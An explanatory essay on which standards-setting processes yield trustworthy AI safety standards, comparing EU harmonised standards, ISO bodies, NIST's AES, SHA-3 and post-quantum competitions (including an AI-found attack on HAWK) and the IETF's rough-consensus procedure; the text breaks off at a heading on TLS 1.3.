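# Which standards-setting processes produce trustworthy AI safety standards

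## Technical standards and how to judge the process behind them

A technical standard is a published specification that many parties agree to follow, for a product, a test, a process or a format. Standards set the shape of a plug, the way a phone joins a Wi-Fi network and the safety test for a child's car seat. In artificial intelligence (AI), they cover matters such as how to test a system, how a company should manage the risks of what it builds, and what it should tell its customers. Legislators now write laws that require an AI system to be accurate or robust, and leave a committee to decide what "robust" means in practice. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, draws on more than 500 AI standards and describes a transfer of responsibility from legislators, who answer to the public, to technical bodies that are fairly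 opaque and sometimes captured. A body is captured when an interested party controls the content of a standard at the expense of the people it should serve. Whether an AI safety standard deserves trust therefore depends a good deal on who wrote it and under what rules.

The usual official definition of a standard comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), repeats it, defining a standard as a document for common and repeated use that rests on consensus and has the approval of a recognised body. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but no important group may maintain its opposition on a matter of substance, and the committee must have tried to reconcile the views it heard. The European Union's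 *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) adds that compliance is "not compulsory".

In law, a "standard" is an open-ended test, such as driving reasonably, and a "rule" is a precise one, such as a speed limit. Technical standards are closer to legal rules, and some are very precise. The US standard for child car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the crash dummies' clothes.

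### Who writes standards

A standards body develops and publishes standards. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports that ISO alone has published more than 24,000. ISO's members are national bodies, one for each country. CEN and CENELEC, the two European committees jointly writing standards for AI, also use national representation. Standards bodies of this type work through formal committees whose members represent their countries' national bodies, and each draft passes through fixed stages and ballots.

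Other bodies let people or companies take part directly. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership, and anyone may join its mailing lists and meetings. It decides by rough consensus, which means the group must answer every objection but need not satisfy every objector. Other standards come from open competitions, in which outsiders submit complete designs, the public tries to break them, and an organiser picks the winner. NIST chose the encryption standard AES this way. Newer groups have also formed around AI, including MLCommons, a consortium of companies and others that builds benchmarks. Some standards emerge without a committee. Nvidia's CUDA, a platform for running computations on graphics chips, became a standard in practice because nearly everyone who trained large models used it.

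Governments play very different roles in setting standards. According to NIST, hundreds of mostly private bodies write standards in the United States, and the federal government is one participant among many. In some other countries, the government directs which standards get written and pays for the delegations.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Following a published standard is voluntary unless something else, most simply a contract, requires it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can require the seller to follow a named standard, and a seller who then departs from it has broken the contract. Public purchasing works the same way but puts more pressure on sellers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) lists government procurement among the ways voluntary standards become less voluntary, since a firm that wants the government's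 business may have to comply.

Standards can also gain influence through the courts. When somebody sues for negligence over an injury, the court must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can conveniently compare the defendant's conduct with a widely accepted standard. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), which argues for governing AI mainly through private standards, notes that following such a standard may count as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive evidence.

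Laws and regulations can also refer to standards. The US workplace safety regulator often refers in its rules to standards from the American National Standards Institute, a private body, and updates the rules when new versions appear. The European Union's method is less direct, but it matters most for AI. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to state only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards.

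The European Commission sends the standards body a request that sets a deadline and content requirements, and the body has a month to say whether it accepts. Its committees draft the standard, but only representatives of the national standards bodies decide whether to adopt it. The Commission then assesses the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. This gives the standard a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a product has to disprove its conformity.

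*Article 40* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover" the Act's requirements. A developer that follows a standard on record-keeping therefore gets no presumption that it meets the requirements on human oversight. A company may ignore the standard and show compliance by other means, but it then loses the presumption, so even a voluntary standard can be hard to refuse.

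The EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing a set of them. The European Commission reads that ruling narrowly. In its reply to a complaint about the AI standards, it argued that a draft has no legal effect before its reference is published, so the public's right of access does not extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, which are the records of how a private committee arrived at the standard.

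### Four kinds of standard

AI standards differ in what they fix, and the differences affect both how a standard can fail and who would notice.

A product specification defines what a product must do or contain. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry-led consortium, writes such specifications for certifying the source of images, video and other media. An evaluation standard defines how testers examine an AI system and report the result. For example, ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, covers measuring the performance of classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories.

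A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation's procedures but not for the measured behaviour of its product, so a company could follow one faithfully and still release a system that behaves badly. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not suitable for meeting the AI Act's requirement to run a quality-management system, because the standard's aims and definitions, including its definition of "risk", do not match those of the law.

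A reporting format specifies what a disclosure must contain so that readers can compare disclosures. Longpre and colleagues called in 2025 for a common template for reporting flaws in AI models, and Mueller and Yoo treat this template as a candidate for a standard. They point out that the model descriptions AI companies publish vary widely in scope and often lack the detail an outside evaluator needs.

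Standards of any of these kinds can apply to processes or outcomes. A process standard might require a company to carry out an impact assessment, while an outcome standard might set an error rate that a system must not exceed. Schiff sees a trade-off between the two. An auditor can easily confirm that a company followed a procedure, but the company may only have been ticking boxes. A threshold applies to the result people care about, but it can be hard to audit, and companies may try to game it. Existing technical documents on robustness and bias often set no threshold, which avoids gaming but leaves the required level of performance undefined.

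### Quality, capture and adoption

**Quality** means that a specification withstands attack and does what its authors say it does. The clearest way to test this is to publish the text and let capable outsiders try to break it. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, a hardware encryption system that gave law enforcement a built-in way to read the traffic. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published serious flaws in the scheme. Few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

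Critics test an evaluation standard differently from a cipher. They might look for a system that passes the test but lacks the property it is meant to measure, or give the same text and the same system to two laboratories and see whether they agree. Some defects can be found just by reading the standard. The European Commission's checklist for reviewing draft harmonised standards includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. Meeting such criteria is necessary but far from sufficient, since a perfectly reproducible test can measure the wrong thing. NIST also warns that a standard that gets ahead of the underlying science may turn out to be unhelpful or even technically incoherent.

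Judging **capture** requires knowing who could change the text and whether the changes served their interests. Membership lists, editors' names and voting rules help show who had that power. Successive drafts, with a record of who proposed each change, help show who benefited. EU law provides a benchmark, because the European Union counts "independence from special interests" among the founding principles of its standards system.

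Mueller and Yoo describe how companies can capture a standards process without anyone breaking a rule. Large companies employ full-time standards staff who can answer every proposal and submit many of their own, while a charity may struggle to send one person to the meetings. Companies also know the technology better, so other participants may not notice whom a design choice favours. A dominant firm can steer a standard towards requirements that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Mueller and Yoo nevertheless think the danger is somewhat exaggerated, because chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things and check one another, and because companies lobby regulators too. Their first reason is weaker for safety standards than for most others, since firms that compete fiercely may still share an interest in a lenient test.

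The presence of industry is not itself evidence of capture, because the people who understand a system well enough to specify a test for it often work for the company that built it, and a company's amendment may simply correct a mistake. The interested party may also be a state, as with the Clipper chip. The second observation therefore matters, and it is often the harder one to make. On the internal platform of the committee writing the EU's AI standards, the European Commission could see which national body had appointed each expert but not who employed them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, closed an inquiry into the matter in November 2026. The decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), cleared the Commission of maladministration, but the Ombudsman encouraged it to press standards bodies for more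 openness.

**Adoption** concerns who uses a standard, and whether they choose to or have to. According to NIST, most standards bodies do not track what happens to their standards after publication. They may know how many copies they sold or how many countries took up the text, but both are loose proxies for use.

Why a standard is adopted matters as much as how widely. Buyers and manufacturers chose Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for local networks because it had better range and speed, even though many people had expected Bluetooth to become the usual choice. Their decision was therefore evidence about the two designs. Use of a harmonised standard is weaker evidence of its quality, because the legal advantage would attract companies even if the text were mediocre. Companies also have less reason to adopt AI standards than they had to adopt Wi-Fi. Two devices must share a protocol to communicate,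 but an AI system usually works just as well if its maker follows no standard, and following a standard against biased outputs may cost money without bringing any in.

Letting companies choose among standards can even reward weak ones. Companies may take a proposal to whichever body is most likely to accept it, a practice known as forum shopping, and then adopt the lenient standard that results. Mueller and Yoo reply that the threat of regulation and the prospect of a public outcry deter companies from doing this. They can cite empirical work on corporate environmental policy to support the first claim, but the outcry is hypothetical, and the public would have to notice which of two technical documents a company had followed. High adoption is therefore poor evidence of a standard's quality unless other evidence supports the same conclusion.

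### The limits of comparison

These tests do not make all standards comparable. A cipher has one job, to keep a message unreadable without the key, and a successful attack shows that it has failed. An internet protocol has to let independently written programs exchange data, and failures show up as broken connections. A management procedure has no such definite test, because when it works, the result is accidents that did not happen. Many AI standards also involve value judgements that no experiment can settle. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of whether a dataset is "representative", which could be a mathematical, legal or moral question. A process's good record in choosing ciphers is therefore only indirect evidence that it would write a good procedure for managing risk.

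Bodies also differ in the subjects they take on. By June 2024 the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 28 projects and had another 33 in progress. NIST counted three of the published projects and four of those in progress as mainly about measurement. Much of the rest concerned concepts and governance, where a text can be vague or unhelpful but can rarely be shown not to work. A body that picks such subjects will have few recorded failures, however good or bad its process is. Participants also choose which body to work in. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers, tired of slow debates at the IETF, set up the World Wide Web Consortium to standardise the web. Any later difference in speed between the two bodies reflects the people and the subject that moved as well as the rules.

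Secrecy also distorts the record of known failures. Many standards bodies keep their drafts from the public and charge for the finished text, sometimes hundreds of pounds, so fewer outsiders can find faults. An open process exposes its mistakes early and often, sometimes before anyone has used the standard, while the same mistakes in a closed process may surface years later or never. Counting known failures would favour the closed body, so a fair comparison has to account for how many people could examine each standard, and for how long.

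## Open competitions: AES, SHA-3 and post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographers have more experience with open competitions than anyone else, mostly through contests that NIST ran. One produced the AES cipher, finished in 2001, and another produced the SHA-3 hash function, finished in 2015. A third, for methods that can withstand attacks by quantum computers, is still running.

### Why NIST held a contest

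A block cipher scrambles data in blocks of fixed size, and only someone with the secret key can unscramble them. The US standard from 1977 was DES, whose key is 56 bits long. An attacker can always try every key, and by the late 1990s this was practical for DES. In 1997 thousands of computers working together found a DES key in 96 days. A year later a purpose-built machine, Deep Crack, found one in 56 hours.

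The government already had a stronger cipher, the classified one inside the Clipper chip, and let five outside experts examine the design. They reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few people changed their minds about a cipher they could not see. Smid (2021), the official who was responsible for the AES project, argues in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that a cipher the government designed, evaluated and proposed on its own was unlikely to win consensus.

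NIST also had practical reasons to seek outside help. It employed few cryptographers and had generally left the testing of ciphers to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. Its AES team had no money for outside research, but a contest cost little because designers would compete for the honour of winning and anyone who broke a candidate could publish the attack.

### AES step by step

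NIST began by publishing draft requirements and judging criteria in January 1997 and asking for comments. In April, 73 people came to a workshop in Maryland to argue about them. They wanted keys of 128 and 256 bits to be mandatory. Smid thinks this mattered a great deal, because critics had complained about the DES key for twenty years and now the public had set the key length. Few academics came because their travel budgets didn't cover government workshops, so NIST held every later meeting next to an academic cryptography conference.

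The formal call followed in September. Each entry had to encrypt 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Teams had to submit a full specification, source code, their own analysis of known attacks and a commitment to let anyone in the world use the design without royalties if it won. They could not change the design during the first round.

The organisers worried that if the NSA entered a cipher and won, people abroad would think NIST had rigged the contest. The NSA chose not to enter. A harder problem was what NIST should do if the NSA reported, in confidence, a classified weakness in somebody else's entry. NIST might then have had to drop a candidate without explaining why. According to Smid, the two agencies discussed this, found no good solution and went ahead in the hope that it would not happen. It didn't, but the contest people now treat as a model of openness went ahead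 with this problem unsolved.

NIST received 21 submissions, 15 of them complete, from teams in twelve countries. Two hundred people came to the first conference, in California in August 1998, where the teams presented their designs and the audience proposed attacks. During the conference, six cryptographers, four of whom had designed rival entries, wrote up an attack on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's candidate. By the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15 complete submissions.

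Attendees in Rome marked each candidate yes, no or undecided on a feedback sheet. LOKI97 and FROG each got one yes vote and 86 no votes. NIST called the sheet unofficial, but the five ciphers with the best balance of yes to no votes were the five it named as finalists that August.

#### How researchers compared the finalists

Each finalist repeats a scrambling step, called a round, many times. Attackers usually start with a version that has fewer rounds and work upwards, so the gap between the number of rounds they can break and the full number gives a rough security margin. Rijndael, the Belgian entry, has ten rounds with a 128-bit key. By 2000, members of the Twofish team, a rival finalist, could break seven of them, though their attack needed the encryption of nearly every possible block under one key. Serpent has 32 rounds, and the best attack broke nine.

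Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), members of NIST's selection team, warned in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* against relying on any single measure of security margin. A simple design can look weaker because it attracts more attackers in a short contest, and one round of Serpent is not equivalent to one round of Twofish. They therefore described the margins only as adequate for Rijndael and RC6 and high for the other three finalists.

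The third conference met in New York in April 2000 with 230 participants. Much of the new work concerned hardware, and it changed people's minds. IBM's MARS took up the most chip area in every study that included it. Another study tested the ciphers on a smart card after programmers had protected them against an attacker who measures the card's power use. The protection roughly doubled Rijndael's running time and increased that of MARS and RC6 nearly eightfold.

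Attendees again filled in a form, and *AES cryptosystem contenders... a look back*, a post to the math-fun mailing list, gives the counts. Comparing them with Smid's figures for Rome shows how far opinion moved in a year.

| Finalist | Designers | Rome, 1999 (for / against) | New York, 2000 (for / against) | Security margin, in NIST's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen (Belgium) | 77 / 1 | 86 / 10 | Adequate |
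| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen (UK, Israel, Norway) | 52 / 7 | 59 / 7 | High |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and five others (US) | 64 / 3 | 31 / 21 | High |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories (US) | 79 / 6 | 23 / 37 | Adequate |
| MARS | IBM (US) | 58 / 6 | 13 / 84 | High |

At a panel of the finalists' designers, the chair asked each which cipher they would favour if they could not choose their own. Rijmen named RC6. The other four named Rijndael, provided it had at least 18 rounds. Rijmen saw no need for more rounds, and the conference did not agree on the point.

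#### How NIST decided

After public comments closed in May 2000, a NIST team had to choose among the ciphers. It decided against scoring them numerically because many of the criteria were subjective, the public had never agreed on how to weight them, and a formula introduced at the last moment would look unfair. The team also declined to name several winners or a backup, since manufacturers would have felt obliged to build them all. It refused to add rounds to any cipher because people disagreed about how many to add and to which designs, and a change would have undermined two years of performance measurements.

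On 2 October 2000 NIST announced that it had chosen Rijndael for AES. Nechvatal and colleagues acknowledged that "any of the finalists could serve admirably". They praised Rijndael because it ran well on nearly every kind of hardware and software, needed very little memory and was among the easiest to defend against attackers who measure time or power. In its slides on the selection, NIST stressed that the team had considered the data before it picked the algorithm. Some Europeans had expected IBM to win because it had worked with NIST on DES. NIST published a draft standard for comment in February 2001 and approved the final text that December.

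The losers took the AES result well. Schneier, whose Twofish had lost, wrote that he had "nothing but good things to say" about the process. AES has also held up. NIST listed an attack on seven of its ten rounds in 2001, and the improved attack that Anthropic published in 2026 also covered seven, even though the attacker was far more capable than any available in 2001.

NIST was badly wrong about timing attacks. Fast software versions of Rijndael look up values in tables, and Nechvatal and colleagues described table lookups as "not vulnerable to timing attacks". But a processor fetches recently used table entries faster than others, and which entries it needs depends on the key, so an observer with a precise clock can learn something about the key. In 2005 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein used this to recover a complete AES key from a server. NIST had given resistance to timing attacks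 as a reason for picking Rijndael. A correct assessment would have counted in Serpent's favour, because it can run without tables, although it was also the slowest finalist in software. Two years of public scrutiny had tested the mathematics much more thoroughly than the behaviour of real chips.

### SHA-3 and the change after the contest

A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. People use it to check that nobody has altered a document, so it should be infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint (a collision) or a file that matches a given fingerprint (a preimage). If the fingerprint has *n* bits, brute force finds a collision in about 2^(*n*/2) attempts and a preimage in about 2^*n*.

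After researchers found serious weaknesses in older hash functions, NIST announced a contest in November 2007, modeled on the AES competition. It drew 64 submissions. In October 2012 NIST chose Keccak, from a team that included Daemen, one of Rijndael's two designers. The procedure had worked much as it had for AES up to this point, but problems began when NIST turned the winning design into a standard.

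Keccak repeatedly mixes an internal state of 1,600 bits. One part of the state, the rate, takes in the message. The rest, the capacity, never receives the message directly and provides the security. With a capacity of *c* bits, the best generic attack takes about 2^(*c*/2) steps. A larger capacity increases security but leaves a smaller rate, so the function processes less of the message per step and runs more slowly.

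The contest rules required preimage resistance of 2^*n* for an *n*-bit fingerprint, so Keccak's designers set the capacity at twice the fingerprint's length. For a 512-bit fingerprint, the capacity was 1,024 bits, which left 576 bits per step for the message. In 2013 NIST proposed halving the capacity. The 512-bit version would then take in 1,088 bits of the message per step, nearly twice as many. Its collision resistance would stay at 2^256, but its preimage resistance would fall from 2^512 to 2^256. For a 256-bit fingerprint, preimage resistance would fall from 2^256 to 2^128.

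The proposal was technically reasonable. No foreseeable computer can perform 2^128 steps, so if collisions can be found in that many, requiring 2^256 steps to find a preimage adds little security. Keccak's own designers supported the change. But the other 63 submissions had competed under the stricter rule, and some might have been faster under the looser one. Then, in September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and suspicion fell on Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST random-number generator. NIST's plan to lower a security level now looked sinister to many people, though nobody produced evidence that anyone had tampered with SHA-3.

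NIST gave way that November. The standard it published in August 2015 keeps the original capacities for its four fixed-length functions. It also includes two functions with outputs of any length, SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, which use the smaller capacities, for developers who want more speed. Bernstein thinks the outcome did real harm. He calls the 2^512 target useless and blames it for a slower function, complaints about performance and slower deployment. If he is right, NIST gained the public's trust by accepting a somewhat worse standard. However, the critics could object so precisely only because the contest had fixed a public baseline. If NIST had designed the function in private, nobody outside would have known that the capacities had changed.

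### Post-quantum cryptography: Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK

A large quantum computer could break most of the public-key cryptography in use today, including the digital signatures that let a browser check which website it has reached. In August 2016 NIST asked for comments on draft requirements for replacements, and the following year it accepted 69 candidates. The candidates relied on several branches of mathematics, and researchers had not spent long trying to break schemes based on some of them. NIST planned from the start to choose several winners.

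In 2022 two candidates that had survived for years were broken within six months. Rainbow, a signature scheme dating from 2005, had reached the final group. In February Ward Beullens, a cryptographer then at IBM, showed how to recover a secret key for its smallest proposed size in about 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on a shared key, had just advanced to a fourth round of review when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack in July that took about an hour. Their attack relied on a 1997 theorem that was older than SIKE but came from a part of geometry few cryptographers had studied.

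NIST had standardised neither scheme, so in that sense the contest worked, though only narrowly. Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on live web connections in 2019, but they had combined it with a conventional method, so an attacker would have needed to break both.

#### The attack on HAWK

In 2022, NIST called for more signature schemes because it had too few different kinds. One entry was HAWK, whose designers included Léo Ducas and others at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and was in the third when the AI company Anthropic published an attack on it on 28 July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked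 with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

HAWK's security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it for an attack, but nobody had established whether finding one was feasible. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One of them considered the decisive idea and dismissed it as infeasible, and another made it work. For HAWK's small 256 size, the work needed to recover a key fell from an expected 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger sizes remained impractical to attack, but users would have needed keys twice as long for the same protection,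 and short keys had been much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com noted in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Anthropic called the attack an expected result, since NIST publishes candidates so that people can find flaws before anyone deploys them. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* instead emphasized the years of expert review that had missed the problem. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presented the discovery as a sign of both AI's promise and how hard it is to make digital security last.

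Anthropic is right about the outcome. No product used HAWK, no user lost anything, and the designers had heard of the attack in June, before the public did. But that outcome depended on when a capable attacker happened to turn up. This one was Anthropic itself, a company outside the contest with a new model to try out and money to spend. If it had become interested in lattices three years later, HAWK might already have been a standard. The episode therefore weakens "survived two years of review" as evidence of security, for HAWK and for every candidate with a similar record. The length of a review is a poor measure of how much skilled effort went into attacking a design, which is what counts.

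Anthropic's work on AES gives a rough comparison. For about the same money, the same model sped up the best attacks on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800. An attacker would still need the encryptions of 2^105 chosen blocks, and the work did not weaken the full ten-round cipher. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), rightly calls the two results very different in quality. The comparison is not controlled, because different researchers ran the two projects with different set-ups. Still, the results barely affected AES, which had faced 25 years of public attack, but took away most of the appeal of the other scheme, which had faced only two.

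### Bernstein's critique

Bernstein has organised a competition (CAESAR, for ciphers that also detect tampering) and entered designs in others. He does not want to abolish competitions, and says he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without one. But he complains that cryptographers blame each failure on the algorithm and keep using the same selection process without asking how often the process fails.

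#### Too many candidates

A specialist can take months to attack a single design carefully, and a contest may present dozens at once. Smid counts 28 papers of comments in the first round of the AES contest, an average of fewer than two for each of the 15 candidates. At that rate, "no known attack" can mean that no one tried very hard. The post-quantum contest had more than four times as many entries, and harder mathematics.

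Supporters can answer that this is why contests have rounds. Researchers usually break weak entries quickly and then turn to the survivors. They submitted 37 papers for the last AES conference, more than seven per finalist. Even so, some attendees thought the analysis too limited. One of them, Ronald Rivest, a designer of RC6, suggested that NIST encourage more analysis after the standard was in place. Rainbow and SIKE also weaken the supporters' answer, because researchers broke both after the field had narrowed.

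Few standards bodies have had their judgement tested as directly as NIST has. Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* compares how many designs have since failed in three groups: all those submitted to the first post-quantum round, those still unbroken when that round ended, and those NIST took forward. If NIST's experts could tell sound designs from those that had survived by luck, their picks should fail less often than the other unbroken designs.

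AI may ease the shortage of analysts, but people still have to check the attacks it finds. The model took a week to find its attack on seven-round AES, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. If models produce hundreds of such results, organisers will have too few people to check them.

#### Speed over safety margin

Speed is easy to measure and rank, but nobody can measure how secure an unbroken cipher is. Once several candidates look safe, they tend to compete on speed. Bernstein points out that a buyer who knows how fast a cipher needs to be will accept any that is fast enough, while a buyer who doesn't know will want the fastest. Designers then have a reason to reduce the security margin and to exaggerate how much speed matters.

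He cites a much-quoted report in which Akamai, a company that delivers web pages, said that a delay of 100 milliseconds could cut online sales by up to 7%. Akamai's own graphs show that the very fastest pages also sold less. Perhaps slow pages put customers off, or perhaps a page's content affects both its loading time and its sales.

NIST's choice of Rijndael as AES fits the pattern. NIST put security first, but it found all five finalists adequate and then chose largely on performance. Rijndael, with an "adequate" security margin, beat three ciphers with "high" ones. On one smart-card processor, Serpent needed 15,687 clock cycles for a task that took Rijndael 7,086. Rijndael's margin has been enough, but NIST could not have known in 2000 that it would be, and four of the five designers on the panel had wanted more rounds.

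The best reply is that people switch off slow encryption, and Bernstein himself finds one such case convincing. For years Google exempted cheap Android phones from its rule that phones must encrypt their storage, because AES ran too slowly on them. In 2019 Google introduced an alternative, Adiantum, and began to encrypt those phones too. On a common low-cost chip, Adiantum ran at 112 megabytes a second and AES at 20. Speed therefore affected the security of those phones' owners. The case also shows that AES, which NIST had chosen for running well everywhere, was too slow for a very large number of people.

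#### The organiser's discretion

NIST listed its criteria for AES in advance but never said how much each would count. An organiser with that much freedom can justify almost any of the finalists, and outsiders can't easily tell a sound judgement from a biased one. NIST argued that no formula would have won agreement, and the public comments support this. It also published those comments and its own reasons, so anyone could see what it had considered. Because of this, Bernstein could identify the exact sentence in NIST's reasoning that his timing attack showed to be wrong. But publication does not reveal motives, and it does little about a private warning from an intelligence agency.

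After the scandal over Dual_EC_DRBG, a visiting committee of outside advisers reviewed NIST's cryptographic work and in 2014 strongly encouraged the agency to develop standards through open competitions "where appropriate".

### What a competition needs

In an open competition, the entries have to do the same job. AES came close to this ideal because every candidate used the same block size and key sizes, so a programmer could swap one for another. Post-quantum signature schemes differ more. One has short signatures but signs slowly, another is fast but has large keys, and the right choice depends on whether the device is a web server or a bank card. NIST's plan to choose several winners was a sensible response, although analysts have to watch each additional design.

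People also have to agree on what counts as a break. For a cipher, the benchmark is the work needed to try every key, which averages 2^127 attempts for a 128-bit key. An attack that needs clearly less work is a break, even if the designer disagrees. The most persuasive attacks are programs that anyone can run. Anthropic released demonstration code for HAWK, so HAWK's designers could check the result themselves, whereas no one will ever run the seven-round attack on AES. A competition to design a test for deception in AI systems would have no such benchmark unless the organiser defined in advance what counts as defeating the test.

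A competition also needs enough capable people who want to break the candidates. AES had rival teams, who gained whenever another candidate fell, and academics who needed papers. NIST went to their conferences when they did not come to Maryland. SIKE's history suggests that numbers alone are not enough, since the people who understood the relevant geometry were mostly working on something else. A modern organiser could also pay for attacks. Even $100,000 per candidate is little compared with the cost of replacing a broken standard, though it would pay only for the kinds of attack that current AI models can find.

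Finally, when several entries remain unbroken, somebody has to choose one, and the losers have to accept the choice. NIST earned that acceptance in 2000 by publishing the material it had reviewed and by picking a Belgian cipher over three American ones. In 2013, NIST proposed a change to SHA-3 that the winning designers supported, but many people who followed its work no longer believed the agency.

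## Rough consensus at the Internet Engineering Task Force

IETF participants write a single text together instead of entering a contest in which an organiser picks the winner. They argue about the text until a chair judges that they have dealt with the objections. Much of the internet runs on the resulting standards, including TLS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website.

### From draft to RFC

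Anyone can start the process by posting an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) set out the procedure that the IETF still broadly follows. Under these rules, a draft lapses after six months unless its author posts a new version, and many drafts go no further.

A draft that attracts interest may be taken up by a working group, which consists of a mailing list, a charter and one or more chairs. The chairs ask the list whether the group should adopt the draft. If they judge that it should, the group takes control of the text, and the author becomes an editor who writes down what the group agrees. Participants then argue by email, often for years, and in person at three meetings a year. Anything they decide at a meeting has to go back to the mailing list, so people who could not travel still get a say.

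When the chairs think the draft is ready, they announce a working-group last call, usually for two weeks. If they find rough consensus, they send the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG). Most of its members are area directors, who supervise the working groups in a field such as security or routing. The IESG issues another last call to the whole IETF, and specialist reviewers look for problems. Any IESG member can hold up the draft by filing a "discuss", an objection that the authors have to resolve. Once the IESG approves the draft, it comes out as an RFC, which anyone can read for free. Nobody may alter an RFC after publication, so correcting a serious mistake means publishing a new one.

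Not every RFC is a standard. Standards-track documents start as Proposed Standards, but the IETF also publishes Informational RFCs, which under Bradner's rules represent neither community consensus nor a recommendation.

A participant can appeal if they believe the group ignored their views or made a technical choice bad enough to endanger the result. The appeal goes to the chairs, then to the area director, then to the full IESG and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee. The trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation, hear only complaints that the rules themselves are unfair. A nominating committee chooses the members of the IESG and the IAB. The IETF draws that committee's ten voting members by lot from volunteers who attend regularly, and no more than two may share an employer.

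### What the chair looks for

The IETF's guidelines for working groups set only loose bounds for rough consensus. Agreement from 51% of the group is too little, 99% is more than enough, and the chair decides whether the group has reached rough consensus. In *On Consensus*, Resnick (2014) offered chairs a better test than a percentage, which is whether the group has answered every objection.

Resnick imagines a working group with more than 100 active participants, nearly all of them happy with a new protocol. A few people point out that it will congest the network and has no way of slowing down when that happens, but nobody replies. The chair issues a last call, and 100 people write in to say that the document is ready. According to Resnick, the group still lacks even rough consensus, because nobody, including the 100 people who wrote in, has answered the objection about congestion.

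Rough consensus can also exist when most participants object. In another of Resnick's examples, a handful of experts agree on a protocol, except for one who wants to replace a well-understood algorithm with a more elegant one. The others consider the idea and decide that the gain isn't worth the risk. The dissenter then recruits a hundred people to join the mailing list and demand the elegant algorithm. The chair can still declare rough consensus, because the group has already considered the point and the newcomers have added nothing to it.

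This is also why chairs at IETF meetings often ask people to hum instead of raising their hands. A hum gives a rough idea of how many people care and how much, but nobody can count it. Resnick wants chairs to use the hum to find out who objects and then ask why.

Not everyone in the IETF accepted Resnick's account of its customs. *Review of draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that he was proposing fundamental enhancements to existing practice while appearing to explain it. Under the older guidelines, the group's "dominant view" shall prevail, with the only caveat that volume and persistence don't make a view dominant. Resnick's document is an Informational RFC and isn't binding. A chair can therefore judge consensus by which view dominates or by whether any objection remains unanswered, and in a bitter dispute the two tests can give different results.

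### Running code

The IETF's slogan is "rough consensus and running code". Running code matters because a text can seem clear to everyone who helped write it and still be ambiguous. Suppose a specification says that a message begins with its length. One team includes the bytes that hold the length in its count, another doesn't, and neither notices the ambiguity until their programs fail to connect. The teams then compare notes, find the ambiguous sentence and get the group to fix it. This works only if each team writes its own code from the published text, since two products built on the same code would share any misreading.

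Under Bradner's procedure, a specification could leave the first level of the standards track only if it had at least two independent implementations that worked together, and the group had to cut any feature that two implementations had not demonstrated. But the first level normally required no code, and many widely used protocols never left it. Running code is therefore more a habit than a rule, though a 2026 IETF draft to update Bradner's procedure still lists "prior implementation and testing" among its goals.

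The same check would work for any text that two teams can carry out separately, including a test procedure. But it can't show that a protocol is secure, because two programs can follow an insecure protocol perfectly and exchange data without errors.

### How TLS 1.3 came to be analysed before release

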